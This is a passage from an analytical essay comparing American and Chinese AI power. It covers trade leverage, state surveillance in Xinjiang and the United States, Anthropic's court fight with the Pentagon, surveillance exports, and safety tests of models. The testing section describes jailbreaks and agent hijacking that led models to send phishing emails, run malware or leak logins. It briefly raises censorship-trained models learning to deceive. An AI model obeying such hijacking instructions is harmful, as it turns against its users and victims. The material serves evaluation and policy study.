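An example with invented numbers shows how the restraint could disappear. Suppose a hegemon wants a concession worth $10 billion from a weaker country, and demanding it brings a 50 percent chance of losing trade that is worth $40 billion to the hegemon. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the hegemon should not make the demand. If automation can replace three quarters of what the hegemon gets from that trade, the expected loss falls to $5 billion, and the demand becomes worth making.

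The hegemon would also lose some of its leverage. For example, an American tariff would not hurt a Vietnamese factory that had already lost its American customers. But the hegemon would gain power as a supplier, because Vietnam would want its AI, medicines and machines, and might have little to offer in return.

With a lead in AI, China might need foreign customers for longer than the United States would need foreign workers. The United States bought $1.24 trillion more goods than it sold in 2025, while China sold $1.19 trillion more than it bought. Automated factories could directly replace American imports, but in China they would produce even more goods that needed buyers. This modestly favours a Chinese lead, though it depends on a policy the Communist Party could reverse by letting Chinese households consume far more of what the country makes.

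Trade can benefit both countries even when one is better at everything. As long as chips and electricity are scarce, the leader should use them for its most valuable work and buy the rest from abroad. But this doesn't guarantee that people abroad would earn a decent living, or that the leader would lose much if the trade ended.

The leader would also still need copper, cobalt and land, some of which lie in other countries. That would give Chile and Congo some bargaining power, though the leader might need their mines without needing the people who live nearby. Countries without such resources have more reason to bargain early. Vietnam, for example, can negotiate for access to AI or a share of the income from it while Americans still want its shoes and phones and China still wants to sell it parts.

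## AI surveillance at home and sold abroad

Both governments already use AI to watch people, so we can guess less about how a leading country might use it for surveillance. China has gone much further at home. The United States uses similar tools on a smaller scale, often against foreigners, and companies in both countries sell them abroad. Most of the evidence is about facial recognition and police databases. A country that dominated AI would have far better tools, but it might well use them for the same purposes.

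### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure whether facial recognition helps the CCP prevent protests. They found 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 in a database of events extracted from news reports. They also searched about three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies and found 28,023 by public security agencies, mostly local police. One police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

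Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly, a city and the countryside around it) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, police purchases of AI rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. The unrest may not have caused the purchases, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. To test this, the economists looked at unrest they could predict from the weather, since a thunderstorm may keep protesters at home but does not affect the police budget. Police also bought more AI after this unrest, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large.

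It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest rose in each place when the weather favoured it. One standard deviation more police AI cut that rise by about a quarter, or by half or more if the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

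AI that banks, hospitals and schools bought had no clear effect on unrest either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern, well-run local government. A history of unrest also didn't change how a place responded to the weather. But unlike the weather, the amount of police AI in a prefecture isn't random. A prefecture that buys a lot of it may also recruit more informers or be quicker to buy off angry residents. The estimate for AI alone is also imprecise, and in its simplest version it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

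Even if the effect is real, it applies only to the extra unrest that the weather brings, so it doesn't show how many protests facial recognition has prevented in total. The economists warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is some of the first statistical support for the argument that AI will free autocrats from depending on human enforcers, although these departments still have many patrol officers.

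The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49 percent more software, including software for shops and other private customers, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression may therefore have helped China become good at this kind of AI. Its benefit for large language models is less clear, because they learn mostly from text and need scarce chips more than police video.

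Other recent work suggests that technology is a smaller part of Chinese repression than outsiders often think. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the system depends mainly on the party's organisation, ordinary police and many informers, perhaps one person in a hundred. Eddie Yang, another political scientist, found that data from a repressive country contain less information about who is unhappy, because people who fear punishment hide what they think. Better software may not solve this problem. In Yang's experiments, an AI censor trained on more heavily censored text made more mistakes, and it did worst in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they meant.

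Protests also continue. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against COVID lockdowns. Police later used phone records to trace some of them, but the government dropped the lockdown policy within weeks. Freedom House, an American non-profit that tracks dissent in China, counted 45 percent more protests in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Most were about unpaid wages, housing or land, and few threatened the party. Chinese surveillance seems to be better at stopping people from organising a movement than at stopping them from protesting.

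Language models may also help with surveillance, because they can process messages that nobody had time to read before. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built it.

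### Xinjiang

*AI-tocracy* says little about Xinjiang, the north-western region where Chinese surveillance has been harshest. Its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, including Xinjiang's regional government, which signed almost 40 percent of the contracts there. The evidence for what happened in Xinjiang comes from leaked documents, satellite images, former detainees and the surveillance software.

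From 2016 the authorities in Xinjiang built a police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combined checkpoint scans, camera footage, phone data and reports from officials who visited people's homes. Human Rights Watch obtained and reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with it. The app flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity, often avoiding the front door, or driving a car registered to somebody else. It also flagged WhatsApp and dozens of other common programs as suspicious.

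According to a leaked bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training" and arrested another 706. Researchers estimate that the camps held a million people or more at their peak, most of them Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational schools that helped to end terrorism, and says that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. Many Uyghurs are still serving long prison sentences.

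Much of this technology was crude. According to Human Rights Watch, the platform relied largely on simple rules of the form "if this, then investigate", which programmers could have written decades ago. Some tools were more advanced. In 2020 the research firm IPVM found a Huawei document that described testing facial recognition with an alarm for Uyghur faces, though Huawei said it was only a test.

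The campaign also needed a lot of people. Xinjiang advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in the year from August 2016, and party officials moved into Uyghur homes for days at a time to watch the families. The campaign would have failed if enough police officers and officials had refused to take part, but there is little sign that many did, so the need for human enforcers did not protect the Uyghurs. Better AI would have made the campaign cheaper and perhaps easier to keep up, but the party was willing to run it without better AI.

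A Chinese lead in AI would therefore be most dangerous to people whom the party already regards as a threat. It is less certain that the party would treat people in other countries as it treated the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, a territory that it considers its own and had long feared losing. It has no such fear about Kenya or Peru. But Xinjiang is reason enough to worry about any population that comes under Beijing's direct control, starting with Taiwan's.

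### Immigration enforcement and policing in the United States

The closest American equivalent is immigration enforcement, because the government has broad powers over noncitizens and much of the data it needs to find them. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps agents to choose whom to deport and to track who has left the country.

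ICE agents also carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with government photographs. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in 2025 and later published a government document about it. People cannot refuse a scan, and the government can keep the picture for 15 years even if the person is American. A senior Democrat in Congress said ICE officials had told his staff that agents could trust a match over a birth certificate.

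The State Department has used AI to search the social media accounts of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas, so it can cancel their visas. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government's wider campaign to deport foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian views violated the First Amendment. The judge wrote that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same right to free speech as citizens. By then several students had spent weeks in detention, and many others had presumably decided to keep quiet.

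Police departments use facial recognition mainly to identify suspects. In 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters and held him for about 30 hours because software had wrongly matched him to footage of a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. By January 2025 The Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind. It later reported that police in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private network of face-recognising cameras for two years, although a city ordinance allowed only much narrower use. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

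These cases are bad, but they are unusually easy to find out about because a newspaper could investigate the police and a victim could sue them. Chinese citizens have won lawsuits against businesses that scanned their faces, including a wildlife park in Hangzhou, but they have no realistic way to stop the police from scanning them. Nobody can say how many people in China have been in Williams's position, so a count of known abuses would make the United States look worse relative to China than it is.

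American surveillance also differs from China's in scale and purpose. No American agency has used AI to put a million people into camps for their religion. But American practice has moved in a worrying direction since 2025, and it doesn't affect only foreigners, because an agent looking for an illegal immigrant in a crowd has to scan citizens too.

### What the law gives foreigners

Foreigners outside the United States have very little protection from American surveillance. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican man's homes in Mexico. Section 702, part of a surveillance law that Congress passed in 2008, let agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without an individual warrant, as long as the targets were outside the country. The agencies had nearly 292,000 such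 targets in 2024. They needed a court order to target an American, but usually needed no warrant to look for an American's messages among those they had already collected.

Europeans have won somewhat better treatment through their own courts. The European Union's top court struck down agreements on transferring data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, largely because of American surveillance. As with trade, foreigners got rights when the United States needed something from their governments. American companies needed the data, so in 2022 President Biden set up a special review court for complaints from approved countries, which do not include Kenya.

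China offers foreigners even less legal protection. Its 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and no Chinese court will hear a foreigner's complaint about that work. China paid for and built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. In 2018 Le Monde reported, and China denied, that computers there had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years.

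Better AI would make this gap in the law matter more. An intelligence agency may collect a foreigner's messages today and never read them because it has too few analysts who speak the language. That shortage may have protected the nurse in Nairobi more than any law in either country, but a language model could read every message the agency collects.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 American courts had to decide what the government could do to a company that tried to limit the government's use of AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events, most of which neither side disputes.

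American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The military's terms were looser than the public's and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used its models and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

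In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to decide whom to kill.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise the department would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one and as essential to it in the other.

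Amodei publicly refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on non-military work. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began to drop Claude within days. Yet on March 4, Emil Michael, the official who had called Anthropic a hostile party in a memo, wrote to Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

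The Pentagon did have a serious argument, which was that an army that builds its systems around a model must know the model will work in a war. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, which seems impractical in the middle of a battle. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the Pentagon cannot rely on a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, and filed a brief on the government's side. Many people who don't like Trump would also rather have elected officials than a technology company decide how an army fights.

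The obvious answer to this argument was for the department to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government went much further and tried to stop everyone who works with the military from doing business with Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had acted under two laws and one of them sends challenges straight to an appeals court in Washington. The judges in California and Washington reached nearly opposite conclusions:

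| | Federal court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law is about | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or manipulate one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic got a fair hearing | No, it should have had one first | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |
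| Evidence of a security risk | Slim | Ample |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The difference in the laws explains some of this, since an uncooperative American company fits more easily under "any person" than under "adversary". But the judges also read the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relied on occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Rita Lin, the judge in California, discussed one such occasion, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

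The appeals court also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed using Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had commented to a contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it.

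Politics may have played a part. President Biden appointed Lin, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority. But another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed the judge who dissented, Karen Henderson.

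On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

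### How well the American checks worked

Anthropic's experience is the best real test so far of whether American institutions can restrain a government that wants fewer limits on its use of AI. Some of those institutions did work. Anthropic publicly refused the military, and a month after the president's order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily barred the government from enforcing it. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges. This is very hard to imagine in China, where Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view for about three months after merely criticising the country's financial regulators in October 2020.

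One week after Lin's final ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the other law had stayed in effect because the appeals court refused in April to suspend it. The court was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. If judges defer most to the government in wartime, courts will be least able to check it when it is most tempted to use AI weapons.

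Neither ruling limits what the government may do with AI. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and to get a fair hearing, but agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Forethought recommends competition between suppliers as a protection against coups, but in this case competition made it easier to replace the one supplier that refused. A lasting American ban on AI mass surveillance would have to come from Congress.

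The dispute also took most of a year. That is quick for the courts, but if AI advances as fast as many AI companies now expect, the technology could change a great deal before a final judgment.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans, and its terms had always let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. The two sides never argued about this, but it is the most important detail for people outside the United States. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have protected foreigners, who are the likely targets. But Anthropic based that limit largely on the technology's present unreliability, so its objection would weaken if Claude became more reliable.

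### Who sells surveillance AI, and to whom

Governments can buy surveillance AI that they cannot build themselves. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, the economists who studied protest in China, compiled the fullest public record of these sales for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (latest version 2025). They started with the sources of an earlier report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every maker of such systems they could find, and had people check each result. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China sold the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

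China's lead in the number of deals is small, but its customers are different. Among the 100 largest economies, the average country made this many deals:

| Where the seller was based | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Weak democracies and autocracies bought AI surveillance technology nearly three times as often from China as from the United States, but almost two thirds of their purchases came from other countries. Germany, for example, was the second-largest seller of "smart city" systems, which connect cameras and sensors across a town. If both China and the United States had refused to supply a dictator, he could still have bought from other sellers.

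Beraja and colleagues tested whether China simply sells more of everything to such countries by comparing surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, such as robots and medical equipment. After adjusting for distance and the size of both economies, China was no more likely than other exporters to trade with a given country in those categories, but it was more likely to do so in surveillance AI, by about 47 percentage points relative to the other goods.

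Relative to its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy, though the margin of error is wide, from about 2 points to about 42. The figure for American exports was close to zero. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern.

The timing of purchases is the most suggestive evidence. Weak democracies and autocracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. They did not buy more in the years before, as they might have if economic growth had caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers found no such pattern for mature democracies, for China's other advanced exports or for American surveillance AI. The estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, but it fits their findings from inside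 China, where police also buy surveillance AI after protests.

Countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest also tended to have less fair elections by the end of the period. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused this, since a government cracking down may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. Among weak democracies and autocracies that bought from American companies, they found a decline in election fairness of about the same size, though less certain. Of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest, only one later became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With numbers this small, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in five.

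### What the export data leave out

The list depends on what companies announce, and American companies may be more reluctant than Chinese ones to announce sales to dictators. Beraja and colleagues point out that American companies did announce sales to governments such as Kuwait's. They also got very similar results when they left the United States out of their comparisons between China and the rest of the world, so unannounced American sales don't explain China's unusual pattern. The direct comparison between the two countries could still be missing American sales, so the true American figure for weak democracies and autocracies could be higher than 0.8.

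Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google have announced some kind of ban on such business, the first in 2018. But American sales already leaned towards mature democracies before then, so these policies probably explain little of the difference. The simplest explanation may be that American companies sell to richer customers.

A deal also doesn't necessarily mean repression, since some of the buyers were private companies and a city may use its cameras to catch thieves or manage traffic. Nairobi's police have had a camera network from Huawei and the Kenyan phone company Safaricom for about a decade. The nurse may be glad of it when she walks home from a night shift, though she might feel differently if she had joined the 2024 protests against the government. How the cameras affect her depends mostly on the Kenyan police and courts.

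Sometimes the seller does more than deliver equipment. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan security officials get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. The police then broke up his planned rallies and arrested him and dozens of supporters. Huawei denied the report. Cases like this are much better evidence of harm than a count of contracts, but nobody knows how typical they are.

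The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A government can now download an open-weight model, probably a Chinese one, and use it to read intercepted messages without signing a contract, so future lists of deals will miss more of the trade. The model's developer can't cut off a secret police force that has downloaded it, just as it can't cut off a Kenyan hospital.

### American technology in Chinese policing

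American companies have also sold to the Chinese police. In September 2025 the Associated Press concluded from tens of thousands of pages of documents, many of them leaked, that American companies had, to a large degree, designed and built China's surveillance state. IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor on a national policing system, and IBM's agents sold police in Xinjiang software for finding connections between people. One agent, the Chinese company Landasoft, later copied the software as the basis for a system that flagged people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists.

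Other American companies sold hardware. Thermo Fisher supplied DNA equipment to the police in Xinjiang until 2019, and Intel and Nvidia chips ran a computing centre in the regional capital that processed police video. The companies generally said they had obeyed the law or had not known how their products would be used. Many of the sales were legal. Congress had banned exports of handcuffs and other crime-control equipment to China after the Tiananmen killings in 1989, but the rules left out most newer technology.

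Besides China, such customers included Belarus, which used equipment from Sandvine to block websites after its disputed election in 2020. An American private equity firm owned Sandvine, which cancelled the deal when reporters revealed it.

Washington has sometimes acted against this trade for the sake of people abroad. In October 2019 it restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance companies, citing repression in Xinjiang. A larger American lead would make such restrictions more effective, because fewer buyers could find an equally good product elsewhere. But Washington mostly aims its controls at China and promotes sales to its partners. Several of these partners jail people for criticising the government, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have been among the most eager buyers of American AI chips.

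## Safety and censorship tests of American and Chinese models

A country could also harm others with AI without meaning to. Its developers might release a model that helps someone make a virus or break into a hospital's computers, or build one that nobody can control. Researchers are much better at testing for misuse than for loss of control. American models do better in most of their comparisons, but the best-known result makes the difference between American and Chinese models look simpler than it is.

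### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported on a test that combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing and malware, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

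CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In one test, it ran models as agents in a simulated environment and gave them malicious instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents built on R1-0528 followed these instructions about 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. A clinic in Nairobi that lets an agent handle its email should probably worry more about this than about jailbreaks, because a stranger could exploit the agent without help from the staff.

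TechRepublic reported that CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers, so the test left out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as services, and ordinary customers get them with their makers' filters. The test is therefore a good guide to what criminals can obtain, since they can download DeepSeek's weights too, but a worse guide to how much care each company took.

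CAISI, which ran the tests, also had an interest in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes exports of American AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the findings showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". An article in Just Security, an American online journal, cites CAISI's tests while calling for the United States to "degrade China's AI developers".

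But Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, found much the same pattern when it compared models from 15 developers in late 2025 for *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for their safeguards. This supports CAISI's view of the best American models, though Google's models did not meet that standard.

### Results for models from 2026

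In the most similar newer test, CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the Chinese model did much better. CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking and tried them with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to continually generate new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

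GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, where it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models. It also refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on the software behind the Chrome browser. Those tasks did not use openly malicious wording, so its refusals seem to depend heavily on how a person describes the task.

The *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found the same weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which tried to break into a simulated company network when the testers told it to. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do, so the scores compare how well the models hack, not how readily they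 comply with requests to hack.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, found that safeguards on Chinese models can block direct harmful requests but fail against jailbreaks. In its *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, but once researchers bypassed its safeguards, attacks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time. One public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Moonshot's newest model had helped with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4 percent after a bypass.

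American models differ greatly in how much it costs to jailbreak them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one at more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $58 for every field and $24 for hacking alone.

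These differences matter because an attacker can choose the weakest model. Anthropic's precautions do little to protect a hospital in Peru if the attacker can use Grok or Kimi. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, though experts needed far more effort to break some than others.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, American or Chinese, can train away its refusals. But if a Chinese company took the lead and kept releasing the weights of its best models, anyone could download the world's most dangerous model. Ending these releases would reduce that danger, but other countries would lose a safeguard against having their access to AI cut off.

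### How developers handle safety

Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic gives these figures in *2028*, where it argues for an American lead. The figures cover only published results, so they do not show how much testing the laboratories did in private.

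The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has a broader comparison. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. The panel included Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. On the institute's scale, a score of 4 is an A:

| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
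| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in Britain) | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7. None of the Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, a document listing the dangers a developer tests for and what it would do about them. The reviewers thought these companies mostly left catastrophic risks to the government, and called this "complete passivity".

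The grades favor companies that publish a lot. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute relied largely on public material and a survey that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer. A careful but secretive company would therefore score badly, though outsiders have little reason to trust precautions it won't describe. The article also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks.

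Chinese regulation covers some of the gap. Reviewers for the previous edition of the index (2025) praised Chinese companies for practices that the law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. But these rules do not require companies to show that they can control their next model. Companies also made voluntary promises at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article published after the 2025 round of Chinese commitments, found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their Seoul promises and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

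Outside reviewers also criticize the American companies harshly. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and outsiders cannot tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that its executives wanted. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

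The companies' reports on their own models have problems too. In the 2025 edition, reviewers complained that the tests covered too few risks and that the supposedly external reviewers were not really independent. According to AI News, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that most frontier models had no published results on tests of fairness, security or human agency. Companies choose their own tests, so a customer can rarely compare two models.

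The Chinese companies' weaker record may be partly because they are behind and have less money. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, so it cannot pay for safety teams like those of its American rivals. A Chinese company in the lead would be richer and would attract more scrutiny, but it would also face new dangers first, without an American company's published tests to copy. Today's grades are better evidence of which companies are careful now than of how a Chinese company would behave if it led.

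### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Some Chinese developers are becoming more careful about misuse. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot did this by removing cyberattack material from the model's training. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above its predecessor's 33 percent.

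Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until it published the weights, which it did in November. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), UK AISI found that the model was the first with open weights to match an Anthropic model from June at hacking three simulated networks, and that it did not refuse to attack them.

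Moonshot deserves credit for giving up some performance that paying customers might have wanted. Removing a skill is also a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because a user who strips out the refusals still can't recover knowledge the model never learned. But the cut was small compared with the model's improvement over its predecessor. Anthropic could take a stronger precaution with its best hacking model, Mythos Preview, by giving it only to selected partners, which is impossible once a model's weights are public.

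Concordia AI follows these changes in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In 2026 it reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department and that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. But its tests early in the year showed that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety against loss of control was stagnating.

### Censorship and political slant

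Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's views far more often than American models do. In its 2025 test, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as American models did. In a later test, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about sensitive subjects and measured what share of the party's talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

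A Kenyan who uses the model in English would therefore see little of this censorship, while Chinese speakers in Malaysia or Canada would see much more. This difference is probably not reassuring in the long run, because a developer that can censor one language can censor another. A government with an AI lead would also have more reason to care what foreigners read, because many more of them would rely on its models for news and advice.

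CAISI scored models only for agreement with the CCP, so its tests could not detect bias towards the United States. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2025) tested for bias towards either country. The study asked models in English and Chinese about seven disputes between the United States and China, and worded each question in opposite ways to catch models that simply agree with the user. American models mostly favoured the American side and Chinese models the Chinese side, although several changed their position with the language or the wording.

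Within American politics, models have tended to lean left. For *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and found that most of their answers were left of centre. But questionnaires force models to choose between fixed answers, which they might not do in ordinary conversation. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that were "ideologically neutral", which gives the government some influence over what counts as neutral.

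Individual owners can also impose their views. In February 2025 users discovered that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

The important difference is that Chinese law requires every public chatbot to support the same political line, while an American who distrusts Grok can ask Claude. Having that choice protects foreigners too, as long as several American companies remain near the frontier.

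### Whether censorship teaches models to deceive

Some people worry that censorship has a more dangerous side effect, because training a model to give false or evasive answers about politics may teach it to deceive in general. This would make the model harder to control if it ever developed aims of its own.

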